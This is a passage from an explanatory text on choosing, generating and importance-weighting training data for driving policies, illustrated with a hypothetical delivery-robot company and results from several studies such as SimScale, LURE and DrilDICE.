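Public benchmarks have such biases too. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) notes that NAVSIM emphasises challenging moments and filters out trivial ones, such as long periods of standing still. That makes sense for a test, but tuning a selection rule to NAVSIM does little to make it select clips of waiting at a red light, or detect a policy that stops and never sets off again. Because of the human filter, the tuning also does nothing to make the rule correct a fault that the recorded drivers shared.

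A selection rule's results can also be inflated if it is tuned on the data used to test it. The only validation set that Dimlioglu and colleagues name is navtest, which also supplies their final scores. If the pilot runs used it as well, MOSAIC was tested on the same data used to estimate which cities raise the score, an advantage that coreset did not have. The advantage is probably small, because MOSAIC fits only two numbers per city. PAD avoids the problem by keeping its calibration scenes separate from both test sets. But neither study tested its planner in a city absent from the pool, so neither shows that a well-chosen training set generalises better to new places.

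Selection rules that do not use a driving score still apply a standard for choosing recordings. Uncertainty selection depends on what the first policy happened to learn, and coreset selection depends on which differences that policy's features capture. If the Newtown policy has learned to follow the red cycle lane, its features may describe the lane in detail but contain little about pavement width. Coreset selection would then choose recordings mainly for variation in the lane's shade of red.

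The delivery company should therefore choose its scoring set as carefully as its selection rule. A few hundred labelled scenes from Oldtown would be too few to train on, but they could change which of the many thousands of Newtown clips the rule selects. The company would need different Oldtown scenes for the final test. It would also have to check the rejected clips occasionally, since a clip that scores badly may be the only one with a pram in it.

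## Adding rare and difficult situations on purpose

A selection rule can only choose from clips already in the pool, so if the delivery company's robots have filmed only three prams in a year, better ranking won't add more. To get more, the company can look for prams in recordings its robots would otherwise delete, send operators out to film some, or generate them with a computer. Each option deliberately biases the training sample, in the hope that the robot will handle prams better without getting worse at everything else.

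### Triggers in the vehicle

A robot's cameras record more than it can upload, so the company needs a form of targeted collection using triggers, small programs on the robot that select which clips to keep. A trigger may be a fixed rule, such as keeping the ten seconds around any hard braking, or a classifier, a small network trained to recognise something specific, such as a pram.

Suppose the fleet records 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 show a pavement blocked by a scooter. The trigger catches 60 per cent of these and is right 30 per cent of the times it fires, so it keeps $600/0.3=2{,}000$ clips. Although 70 per cent of the kept clips are false alarms, the share of blocked pavements rises from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, and their weight in the training sum relative to everything else goes up about 42 times.

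The same trigger can do much worse where blocked pavements are rarer. It raises 1,400 false alarms in 99,000 ordinary clips, a rate of 1.4 per cent. In a district with only 100 blocked pavements in 100,000 clips, it would catch 60 of them and raise about 1,400 false alarms, so only 4 per cent of the clips it flagged would show a blocked pavement.

The 400 missed clips matter most if they differ in kind from those that were caught. For example, the classifier may have learned from pictures of upright scooters, and all 400 missed clips might show scooters lying on their side. Fallen scooters would then make up 0.4 per cent of the recordings but be absent from the training set, even though blocked pavements overall had become 30 times as common. A random draw of 2,000 clips would have included about eight fallen scooters. Adding 10,000 random clips to the trigger's 2,000 would add about 40,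 but it would reduce the share of blocked pavements to about 6 per cent.

### Searching for what is rare

Triggers find only what somebody has thought of. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, looked for unusual vehicles in Waymo's recordings without naming them. They trained a vehicle detector on a tenth of the data, then used several rules to pick 1,268 more vehicles for people to label, about 3 per cent of those remaining. Their main rule estimates how densely the known examples cluster around a vehicle's features $x$, as computed by the detector, and scores its rareness as

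$$r=-\log p(x)$$

Another method is to train five detectors and pick the vehicles on which their confidence differs most. The scores below are average precision, out of 100. Large vehicles (over seven metres long) serve as a proxy for rare ones.

| Rule | Large vehicles among those picked | Score on large vehicles | Score on regular vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% | 35.5 | 88.1 |
| Largest predicted size | – | 49.8 | 87.1 |
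| Disagreement | 13.7% | 35.3 | 87.9 |
| Disagreement, only near and clearly visible vehicles | 24.6% | 47.8 | 89.3 |
| Low density | 30.6% | 48.3 | 88.8 |

Selecting data by disagreement yielded five times as many large vehicles as random selection, yet the detector got no better at recognising them. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues explain this by separating rare examples from hard ones. A lorry half hidden behind a wall 80 metres away is hard for any detector, and more such pictures will not help. More pictures would help with a strange trailer in plain view, which is difficult only because the training data contains so few. When the researchers excluded distant and barely visible vehicles, the score on large vehicles rose by more than 12 points. Failing to separate hard examples from rare ones may also have contributed to the poor results of uncertainty selection on OpenScene.

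The size rule, which works like a trigger, improved the detector on the one kind of vehicle it targets but gave the lowest score on regular vehicles. Size was the only kind of rarity the experiment scored, so it does not show how well the density rule finds vehicles that are rare in other ways. The examples that the density rule ranked as rarest included a motorcycle under a trailer and a lorry's loading ramp, but also some wrongly labelled boxes, so a person still has to check what it finds.

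*VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to describe each image in words, reduces the description to keywords, and counts how often each keyword occurs in the whole pool. For street scenes, it treats an image as being as rare as its least common keyword. If "car" occurs 80,000 times, "pavement" 70,000 times and "horse" 12 times, an image with all three gets a count of 12. The average would be about 50,000, which would hide how rare the horse is.

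Asking the model which images look unusual would be simpler, but its answer would reflect what is unusual in its own training data. It might pick out Newtown's red cycle lane, which appears in nearly every clip there. Counting keywords avoids this problem but could still miss a rare arrangement of common things, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, since "child" and "van" are both frequent words. Ye, Meyer and colleagues therefore combine several measures. They first select every clip for which no other clip scores at least as high on every measure and higher on one. Then they remove those clips and repeat the process with the rest. In their image tests, two measures of uncertainty mostly picked out the same images, while keyword rarity picked out different ones, so adding keyword rarity helped more than adding a second measure of uncertainty.

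Searching by language has since become common, and *SMc2f* (2026) describes the field as "rapidly shifting" towards it. An engineer can now type "pedestrian steps out between parked cars" without training a classifier first, but still has to think of the query. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) keeps the counting approach. A language model extracts the elements of each scene from written annotations, and each element gets an inverse document frequency, usually $\ln(N/n)$ for an element found in $n$ of $N$ scenes. With 100,000 scenes, an element found in half of them scores 0.7, and an element found in only ten scores 9.2. People then check the top of the ranking. A third approach, used by *FactorDrive*, is to look for scenes where the planner drives badly. This could find the child behind the van if the planner handles that scene badly.

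### What a few hundred targeted recordings are worth

Das, Buxbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks*, compared targeted recordings directly with general ones. They adapted Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model for cars, to heavy articulated lorries. A lorry often cannot follow a car's path because its trailer cuts the corner. Before adaptation, the model predicted lorry drivers' paths over 6.4 seconds less accurately than a formula that assumed constant speed and rate of turn.

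The researchers fine-tuned the part of the model that generates actions on one of two datasets. The targeted one had 229 scenarios, all of them accident scenes or roadworks. The general one had 14,891 scenarios of lorry driving that nobody had selected for those situations. Every version then had to predict what expert drivers did in 26 other accident scenes and roadworks. With 2, 10, 100 or 200 scenarios from each source, targeted training gave about 19–26 per cent lower error. The full datasets gave these average errors:

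| Training data | Distance from driver's path | Error along the road | Error sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.64 m | 2.17 m | 1.02 m |
| 229 targeted scenarios | 1.17 m | 0.93 m | 0.47 m |
| 14,891 general scenarios | 1.29 m | 1.09 m | 0.48 m |
| General, then targeted | 1.25 m | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |

Training on the 229 targeted scenarios gave slightly better results than training on 65 times as many general ones. Sideways error was almost the same for both, so the model seems to have learned from the targeted recordings mainly when to slow down and speed up.

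However, the test set contained only the two kinds of situation that the targeted data covered. The study therefore shows that training on roadworks improves performance at roadworks, but not how it affects performance on an ordinary stretch of motorway. General data may have taught something the targeted data did not. The model trained on general data was slightly more accurate over the first second, and its average error was lower, at 0.66 metres against 0.70, when each model made 16 predictions and only the best one counted.

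The comparison may also somewhat understate the value of the general data. Every version had the same number of training updates, so the model with 14,891 scenarios trained far less on each one and might have improved with longer training. The test was also open-loop, meaning that the predictions were not used to drive a lorry. Even so, the results suggest that 200 staged encounters with scooters and prams, which an operator could arrange in a few weeks, would help the delivery robot handle such encounters more than another 200 ordinary trips would.

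### Generating difficult situations

Staging works for scooters, but nobody should push a real pram in front of a robot. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, generate difficult situations from ordinary driving recordings, and they tested the results on both difficult and more ordinary scenes. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a recorded scene and move the car off its original path, by up to 20 metres along the road and two metres sideways, while simulated traffic reacts to it.
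2. Let a program drive on from there. One version returns to where the human driver ended up. Another is a rule-based planner that knows the position of everything in the scene and chooses its own path.
3. Draw what the cameras would have seen, using 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from photographs so that a computer can show it from new positions.
4. Discard poor images and demonstrations that break the rules, then train on the rest together with the real recordings.

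The researchers added up to 237,000 simulated scenes to about 100,000 real ones. These are the best EPDMS results for three planners, with GTRS-Dense in its smaller version:

| Planner | Navtest, real data only | Navtest, with simulated data | Navhard, real data only | Navhard, with simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 81.5 | 84.4 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 84.2 | 85.9 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
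| GTRS-Dense | 82.3 | 84.6 | 38.3 | 46.9 |

All three improved on both the broad test and the difficult one, so adding difficult situations does not have to make other driving worse. However, the broad test, navtest, does not fully represent everyday driving because NAVSIM filtered out the most trivial moments.

The navhard gains may come partly from training on images that look like those in the test, because the second half of navhard also uses images made by Gaussian splatting. DiffusionDrive gained 6.3 points on those scenes but only 0.8 on the real images in the first half. The rendered scenes also start from unusual positions like those in the simulated training data, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The other two planners, however, gained at least five points on the real images.

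The benefit of adding clips depended on the simulated driver. Copying the program that returns to the human's path usually stopped helping sooner, because every extra clip from a scene ends in the same place. Реactive traffic also helped, as GTRS-Dense learned more from 120,000 scenes in which traffic reacted than from 141,000 in which it did not.

DiffusionDrive kept improving as simulated data was added, but LTF got worse once there was about as much simulated data as real data. LTF outputs a single path, while DiffusionDrive can represent several. Tian and colleagues suggest that LTF struggled when a scene had several correct answers, as a policy can when it copies operators who disagree about which side of a scooter to pass. With synthetic data filtered by PAD, however, the best amount for LTF was larger than for DiffusionDrive, so the right amount probably depends on the synthetic data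 as well as the planner.

### A deliberate surplus of turns

*FPD-Drive* (2026) uses generated scenes to correct an imbalance in its training data. The original data consisted of 106,000 real scenes and 134,000 from SimScale. Classified by navigation command, 63 per cent were straight driving, 25 per cent left turns and 11 per cent right turns. The researchers then used a video generator, controlled by maps, text descriptions and object positions, to make 96,400 scenes with right turns, 60,600 with left turns and 1,800 with straight driving.

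Combined with the original data, the generated set gives about 38 per cent straight driving, 30 per cent left turns and 31 per cent right turns, although it looks heavily skewed on its own. The quota is based on commands rather than steering-wheel movements, so a recording of a turn can still consist mostly of driving straight, as Kieto found.

With the extra scenes, the planner's score rose from 55.9 to 58.1 on navhard and from 94.9 to 95.5 on navtest, which uses an older version of the driving score. The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on navtest, so there was little room for improvement. Progress rose by 1.8 points, which is enough to explain the whole navtest gain because progress has a weight of 5 out of 12. The score for staying in the drivable area, which practice at turning might be expected to improve, fell from 99.5 to 99.3.

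The study does not compare this surplus of turns with the same number of generated scenes in the original proportions, so the improvement may come from having 158,800 more scenes rather than from the extra turns. Separate scores for left turns, right turns and straight driving would also help show whether the quota worked.

### How the mix changes caution and lane-keeping

In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for good mixes of training scenes. They trained driving policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, each on a different mix of traffic scenes, and kept the mixes whose policies drove best. They then trained those policies further on new variations of the mixes, repeating the process for 12 rounds.

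After one round, Ye, Zhang and colleagues put three initially identical policies into the same scene. The first had trained in the densest and fastest traffic of the three, with a minimum following gap of 2.7 seconds. It accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle. The second had trained in the sparsest traffic, but with quite abrupt movements. It avoided the other vehicle, then overcorrected and left the road. The third had trained in slow, smooth traffic with a minimum gap of 3.9 seconds. It slowed down early and got through. One scene per policy is weak evidence, and the researchers say that these cases do not establish cause and effect.

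Their main experiment is better evidence. It compared four ways of organising training, all starting from the same 400 recorded scenes, with five training runs for each:

| Training mix | Collisions, Waymo scenes | Left the road, Waymo scenes | Collisions, nuScenes scenes | Left the road, nuScenes scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic as it was | 18.2% | 2.8% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Easy scenes first, then harder | 15.2% | 2.6% | 22.9% | 9.2% |
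| Many hazardous scenes | 16.2% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Six stages found by the search | 13.2% | 1.6% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

On nuScenes, the mix with many hazards had the fewest collisions but the most road departures. The differences between it and recorded traffic are small compared with the spread between runs, so they only suggest a trade-off. The drop in road departures with the six-stage mix is clearer. A third of that mix's training is on sparse traffic and complicated road edges, which may well be why its policies left the road less often. A company that adds only dramatic encounters with other road users could easily leave out this kind of practice.

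The six-stage mix had an advantage, though, because the search that produced it used ten times as much training as any policy in the table and scored candidates partly on other nuScenes scenes.

### Needless braking

Adding hazards to the training data can make a policy brake unnecessarily. The clearest example comes from Oh and Lee's results with accident videos, where one of their models got better at recognising when to stop but worse at recognising when to maintain speed.

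The way a trigger chooses clips can cause this by itself. In the earlier example, a policy that could not tell which parked van in 50 hid a child learned to brake at 0.02 of full force at every van. Suppose a trigger meant to record children stepping out keeps 2,000 clips of vans, 600 with a child and 1,400 without. The same policy would learn to brake at 0.3 of full force at every van, 15 times as hard as before.

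This goes beyond covariate shift because the trigger selects clips by what happened after the robot had to decide. That changes both how often a given view occurs and which action is right on average for that view, $p(a\mid o)$. A trigger that fires on the van itself and keeps every pass, with or without a child, adds van clips without changing that average. The company may want its robot to be more cautious near vans than its operators are, but it should choose that deliberately.

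SimScale's results show that adding difficult situations doesn't always slow a planner down. On navtest, the progress scores of LTF and DiffusionDrive changed by only 0.1 points. A larger version of GTRS-Dense did slow down after copying the rule-based planner. Its progress score fell from 89.5 to 86.8, while its collision-avoidance score rose from 97.6 to 98.7. Whether that braking was needless depends on the scene. For comparison, the human drivers scored 87.4 for progress.

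Difficult scenes also made driving less smooth. DiffusionDrive's score for consistency between successive plans fell from 79.6 to 59.6 on navhard's real images and from 72.8 to 31.9 on its rendered ones, but barely changed on navtest. Tian and colleagues partly attribute the drop to the rule-based planner that DiffusionDrive copied.

### Forgetting and telltale images

Fine-tuning only on rare situations gives ordinary driving no weight in the loss, so the loss doesn't prevent the policy from getting worse at it. Das and colleagues left the vision-language part of their model unchanged, which preserves its ability to interpret images. The part that generates actions could still get worse at ordinary driving, and there is no way to tell whether it did without a test on ordinary roads.

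Training on ordinary traffic can also make a model forget rare things. A model that learned what a horse is from internet pictures may lose some of that knowledge after training on months of ordinary traffic. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* assembled a test of 1,000 rare scenes to measure forgetting in fine-tuned driving models. The delivery company would need a test like this and another made up of routine trips, and should run both before and after each update. Tian and colleagues guard against forgetting by drawing every training batch from a mixture of real and simulated scenes, which requires only keeping the old recordings.

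Generated images carry a further risk, because a policy can learn to respond to small faults that reveal a scene is synthetic. In the larger *FPD-Drive* training set, about 78 per cent of the right-turn scenes come from the video generator, compared with about 1 per cent of the straight ones, so the look of generated video predicts a turn. This probably does little harm, because that planner receives the navigation command anyway. But if the delivery company generated only scenes in which a child runs out, its robot could learn to brake whenever the image has slightly smeared edges, which would work in training but fail on a real street. Generating uneventful scenes with the same software would remove this correlation.

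Sharper simulated images also help. Tian and colleagues trained GTRS-Dense on either sharply or poorly reconstructed scenes, using the same number of each. The sharp scenes gave higher navhard scores in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points, but even the poor ones gave better results than no simulated scenes.

### When a fleet chooses its own data

Once the robots are in service, their successes and failures affect what they record. Suppose they have 40 incidents a month, half of them in one narrow passage between two shops. The manager sensibly closes the passage to robots. Incidents fall to 20 a month although the policy has not changed, and the robots stop recording the passage. The next policy is trained without new data from it, so the manager has no reason to reopen it. Takeover recordings cannot fill this gap, because supervisors can only take over where the robots drive.

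Triggers can create a similar loop. Suppose upright and fallen scooters each block the pavement 500 times a month, and the trigger detects 90 per cent of the upright ones and 10 per cent of the fallen ones. The company receives 450 clips of upright scooters and 50 of fallen ones, so fallen scooters make up a tenth of the clips but half of the blockages. If the company then retrains the trigger on those clips, most of the new examples will show the kind of scooter it already detects well.

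A search for rare things partly avoids this, because it gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. The density model of Jiang, Najibi and colleagues gave lower probabilities to vehicles from Kirkland, a separate set of recordings from a different and mostly rainy area. The model measured rarity against the fleet's recordings so far, so much of what a robot sees on its first day in Oldtown would probably count as rare. But the search can only find what a robot has filmed, so it can't help with streets closed to robots.

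The company can break the first loop by having an operator steer a robot through the closed passage every month. It can break the second by saving a random sample of clips, regardless of the triggers, and having someone watch them. If fallen scooters appear in 0.4 per cent of all clips, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 includes at least one is $1-0.996^{1000}\approx98$ per cent. At ten seconds a clip, watching the sample takes less than three hours. For something that appears once in 100,000 clips, the same sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including it, and the company would do better to ask its operators which situations worry them and stage those situations.

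## Correcting for selection with weights

The delivery company now deliberately collects difficult clips, so its policy's average loss on the labelled clips is a poor estimate of its average loss on an ordinary day. Suppose the pool holds 900 ordinary clips, each with a loss of 0.1, and 100 rare ones, each with a loss of 1.0. The average over the whole pool is 0.19. If the company labels 50 of each kind, the average over the labelled clips is 0.55, nearly three times the pool's average.

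Importance weighting corrects this. The company multiplies each loss by its kind's share of the pool divided by its share of the sample. That is $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for an ordinary clip and $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for a rare one, and the average becomes

$$0.5\times1.8\times0.1+0.5\times0.2\times1.0=0.19$$

The company can use such weights to measure a policy's error or to train a policy, but they work much better for measuring error.

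### Weights for clips drawn one at a time

Fixed weights are enough if the company sets its quotas in advance. With an active rule, each clip's chance of selection changes after every draw, because the model's scores change and the chosen clips leave the pool. Farquhar and colleagues designed the Levelled Unbiased Risk Estimator (LURE) for this case:

$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,L_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\,(r_m-1)$$

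Here $N$ is the number of clips in the pool, $M$ is the number the company labels, and $m$ is the position of a draw, from 1 to $M$. The clip drawn at position $m$ is $i_m$, its loss is $L_{i_m}$, and $q_m(i_m)$ is the clip's probability under the rule just before it was drawn. At that point $N-m+1$ clips remain, so a random draw would pick each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$. The ratio $r_m$ is that probability divided by $q_m(i_m)$.

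Suppose each of 100 draws is equally likely to pick an ordinary or a rare clip. On the first draw, each ordinary clip has a $0.5/900$ chance of being picked and each rare clip a $0.5/100$ chance, so $r_m$ is 1.8 for an ordinary clip and 0.2 for a rare one. The factor in front of the brackets is $900/999\approx0.90$, which gives weights of about 1.72 and 0.28. By the last draw, the weights are about 1.89 and 0.11, and over the whole run they average roughly 1.8 and 0.2.

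The plain importance weight, $1/(N q_m)$, gives the wrong answer here because no clip can be drawn twice. Suppose we have already drawn 50 ordinary and 49 rare clips. The losses of the clips still in the pool add up to $85+51=136$, so the next draw's weighted loss averages $136/1000=0.136$. This is 0.054 too low because it leaves out the losses of the clips already drawn. Averaged over all 100 draws, the plain weights give about 0.163 instead of 0.19.

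Farquhar and colleagues first built a simpler estimator that adds the missing losses back at each draw. It is correct on average, but it gives early clips more weight than late ones. Even with random selection, the first of the 100 clips would have a weight of 1.10 and the last 0.90. LURE removes this imbalance, and under random selection all its weights are exactly 1.

Weighted selection can also be more precise than random selection. A random sample of 100 clips contains about ten rare ones, give or take three, so its average typically misses the true value by about 0.026. The half-and-half rule with LURE typically misses by about 0.002 because it draws clips almost in proportion to their losses. If the probabilities were exactly proportional, a single clip would be enough to calculate the true value, but the company would need to know all the losses beforehand.

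In practice, LURE has to predict the losses with a second model, and bad predictions can make it worse than random selection. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) found this on two image-classification datasets, probably because the second model predicted the losses poorly. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) adds that LURE cannot revise badly chosen early weights once the predictions improve.

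Ashouritaklimi and colleagues make the estimate more accurate by using cheap, imperfect labels for the whole pool. Suppose a large vision-language model guesses the right action for all 1,000 clips, and the policy's average loss against those guesses is 0.25. If its average loss on the weighted sample is 0.30 against the same guesses, the sample is probably harder than the pool, so the method lowers its estimate by some fraction of the 0.05 difference. If that fraction is fixed in advance, even poor guesses do not bias the estimate, although they can make it noisier. With 500 labels, the method was more accurate than LURE on all the datasets tested, and it beat random selection in all but one setting, where the two were about level. They also provide confidence intervals for LURE, which the company would need before deciding that one policy is better than another.

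### Clips with no chance of selection

LURE is correct only if every clip left in the pool has some chance of selection at each draw. If the selection rule never picks the rare clips, the estimate tends to 0.09, because LURE in effect assigns zero loss to the hundred missing clips. No weight can correct this, because the sample contains no losses from those clips to multiply.

Many rules fail this condition. A rule that always takes the top-ranked clip, like the uncertainty selection compared with MOSAIC, gives every other clip a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing a clip at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise taking the top-ranked clip.

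The random share makes a correct estimate possible, but not necessarily a precise one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, about ten of 100 labelled clips come from random draws. Each has a weight of nine or ten, while the clips the rule selects have weights of 0.1 or less. The ten random clips therefore carry about 95 per cent of the total weight, and the estimate is hardly more precise than one from those ten clips alone. This is an extreme case of a general problem. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that weights based on selection probabilities correct a rule's bias but add variance. A rule that makes high-scoring clips more likely to be selected, but not certain to be, spreads the weight more evenly.

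The company can weight the clips its triggers collect in the same way. If the robots also keep a random 1 per cent of the clips on which the scooter trigger does not fire, they will keep about four of the 400 clips of fallen scooters that it misses. With a weight of 100 each, those four represent all 400, but an estimate from so few clips could easily be off by half.

It also has to save each clip's selection probability when the clip is drawn. The probability depends on which model version scored the clips and which clips were still in the pool, and it may be impossible to reconstruct both a year later.

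### Weighting Newtown to resemble Oldtown

LURE corrects a sample to match its pool, and the company's pool comes from Newtown. To estimate the policy's error in Oldtown, the company would need a different weight for each observation $o$:

$$w(o)=\frac{p_{\text{Oldtown}}(o)}{p_{\text{Newtown}}(o)}$$

If narrow pavements make up 1 per cent of Newtown clips and 40 per cent of an Oldtown delivery, each narrow clip gets a weight of 40 and each other clip a weight of about 0.61. Among 1,000 Newtown clips, ten narrow ones would then carry 40 per cent of the weight. The effective sample size, usually measured as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, would fall from 1,000 to about 61. Every Newtown street has a red cycle lane, so no weighting of Newtown clips can represent streets without one.

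The company also has to decide which differences between the districts to weight for. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that ignoring a relevant difference biases the model, while weighting for an irrelevant one raises its error. If Oldtown's shopfronts are mostly green, weighting Newtown's few green shopfronts heavily would waste most of the data. The paper's method learns a small set of features that predict the right answer and computes the weights from those. The weights would inherit any shortcut in those features, such as a Newtown policy's reliance on the cycle lane.

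### Why weights often fail to improve training

Weights in the training loss help some simple models. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to points selected from a pool of 101 that lie along a curve. Their selection rule favoured points far from those already chosen. Without weights, the line tilted towards a small, unusual cluster, but with weights it was nearly the same as a line fitted to the whole pool. A straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits badly.

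They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights removed the selection bias from the error estimates, but the network trained with them was slightly worse. In variations with other images, another type of network and a more balanced dataset, weighting either made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which lowers the training loss. They argue that the uncorrected selection bias can offset this effect. Suppose a policy's true losses are still 0.1 on ordinary clips and 1.0 on rare ones, but it has partly memorised its training clips, so its losses on those are only 0.03 and 0.4. The unweighted average over a half-and-half training set is 0.215, close to the true 0.19. The weighted average is $0.9\times0.03+0.1\times0.4=0.067$, far below the true value. Correcting only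 the selection can therefore leave the training loss further from the true loss.

*Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* tested whether overfitting is why weights fail, using networks that overfit less. A depth uncertainty network combines predictions from versions of itself with different numbers of layers, and relies more on the shallow, simple versions while labels are scarce. If overfitting were the reason, weights should have improved these networks' test performance. The weights removed the bias from the error estimates but left test performance unchanged. The paper attributes this to the variance that the weights add, which cancels the gain from removing the bias.

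That result does not rule out the overfitting explanation, because the paper contradicts itself about which bias was larger. Its introduction says the selection bias was larger in these networks, but its results section says the overfitting bias was larger for the datasets shown. If the overfitting bias was larger, Farquhar and colleagues would also have predicted no benefit.

Weights can fail in simple models too. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell whether a street image contained a car. They sampled from 34,345 training images, favouring those that a preliminary model classified with low confidence. Training on the selected images without weights often gave a lower test error than weighting them to correct for the selection. With at least 40 per cent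 of the images, unweighted training could even give a lower error than training on the full set. Images classified with low confidence lie near the boundary between "car" and "no car", so they help to locate it, and correcting for the selection loses much of that advantage.

When Kolossov and colleagues kept less than 30 per cent of the images, mildly favouring uncertain images worked much better than taking only the most uncertain ones. This partly qualifies the poor result for uncertainty selection in the MOSAIC comparison, which took only the most uncertain images. However, Kolossov and colleagues split images from nine continuous drives at random, so many test images were probably near-copies of training images, and the test did not measure performance on new streets.

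Weights may also lose their effect on large networks, because once a network fits all its training examples almost perfectly, there is hardly any loss left to multiply. This is consistent with a small experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), where weights changed an image classifier's predictions early in training but the effect faded as training continued. The weights also made little difference under covariate shift, although the test data may have been unsuitable for detecting a difference. The theoretical analysis in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* (2024) also finds that weights act differently in low-capacity and high-capacity models.

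### Weights for sequences of actions

The weights so far treat each clip separately, but a driving policy's errors matter in the states it will visit, and those states depend on its earlier actions. The policy in the earlier example goes wrong at the first of 100 steps in a tenth of runs. In representative recordings its error rate is 0.001, so the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 10, which correctly covers the ten steps it loses per run on average. If the robot's camera usually starts late, so that first steps make up one frame in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the measured error rate falls to 0.00001 and $T^2\epsilon$ falls to 0.1. This is no longer a valid bound, because the robot still loses ten steps per run.

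Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, try to correct such recordings without knowing how often the expert visits each state. They use the fact that visits have to add up: a robot can be in a place only if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time spent in state $s$ taking action $a$. Then

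$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\,d(\bar s,\bar a)$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the chance that a run starts in $s$, $T$ is the chance that action $\bar a$ in state $\bar s$ leads to $s$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less.

Suppose every delivery crosses a street, a passage and a yard, with the same number of steps in each. Ignoring $\gamma$, this rule requires each place to make up a third of the frames. If 80 per cent of the recorded frames show the street and 10 per cent show each of the other two, street frames need a weight of about 0.42 and the others about 3.3.

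On a real network of streets, many patterns of visits would satisfy the rule. The method, DrilDICE, looks for the one on which the current policy does worst, and trains the policy to do better on it:

$$\min_\pi\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]-\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

Here $C_\pi(s)$ is the policy's mismatch with the expert in state $s$, $d_D$ is the recorded distribution, and $\alpha D_f$ is a penalty for moving too far from it. The weight on each example is $d/d_D$. Without the rule about visits, the search could put nearly all the weight on one difficult state, even if no robot could spend all its time there. To use this method, the company would have to record each action and what followed it.

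Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE on a grid of four rooms, using scores on which random behaviour gets 0 and the expert 100. One room normally supplied 9 per cent of the data. When they raised its share to 40 per cent, behaviour cloning scored 88.5 on average and DrilDICE 95.0. In the worst quarter of runs, the averages were 55 and 80. But a variant that looked for the pattern of visits on which the policy did best, rather than worst, scored 94.2, with 77 for the worst quarter. Most of the gain in this test therefore seems to come from requiring the pattern of visits to be one that a policy could produce, and little from preparing for the worst case.

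They then used simulated one-legged, two-legged and cheetah-like robots. In the unbalanced scenario, they changed the shares of two groups of states or actions, as if one group were cheaper to record. DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of 18 settings. In the time-dependent scenario, they recorded some parts of each run more often than others, as if a sensor failed every summer. DrilDICE came first in 11 of 12 settings, including all of these:

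| Part of the run recorded most | Two-legged robot, cloning | Two-legged robot, DrilDICE | Cheetah, cloning | Cheetah, DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (even) | 29.0 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 44.2 |
| Beginning | 61.5 | 84.3 | 72.7 | 77.1 |
| Middle | 6.7 | 52.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| End | 8.1 | 48.2 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

Even with the weights, the cheetah still did poorly when the recordings contained little of the beginning of each run, which a policy has to get through before it can use anything else it has learned. The recordings in the first row favoured no part of the run, yet the two-legged robot gained more than 50 points, so some of DrilDICE's advantage must come from something other than correcting for biased data collection. It may make better use of small datasets, since it also did better than the other methods when trained on a few complete runs.

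The results also depend on the choice of penalty $D_f$. With another standard choice, the two-legged robot scored 23 instead of 48 on recordings that favoured the end of the run. Every state must still have some chance of appearing in the data, and Seo and colleagues added at least one example of every state to the grid data and complete runs to the robot data. They also assumed that the expert's actions were correct and that the machine always responded in the same way, and they did not test the method on camera images or on roads. The delivery company could correct for its late-starting camera more simply by recording some whole deliveries.

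### Weighting for safety

An unbiased average measures how often the company's policy goes wrong, but it counts scraping a hedge the same as hitting a child. Suppose policy A has a loss of 0.10 on ordinary clips and 1.0 on rare ones, and policy B has 0.12 and 0.9. On the original pool, where 10% of clips are rare, A has the lower average loss, 0.190 against 0.198. If a mistake on a rare clip does 20 times as much harm, the weighted totals are $0.09+20\times0.1=2.09$ for A and $0.108+20\times0.09\approx1.91$ for B, so B is the safer choice.

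In a half-and-half sample, each rare clip would then have a weight of $0.2\times20=4$. The company should store the two factors separately. The 0.2 follows from how it selected the clips, while the 20 is a judgement about harm that it should be able to defend and change. If it stored only the 4, it could no longer recover the average corrected only for selection.

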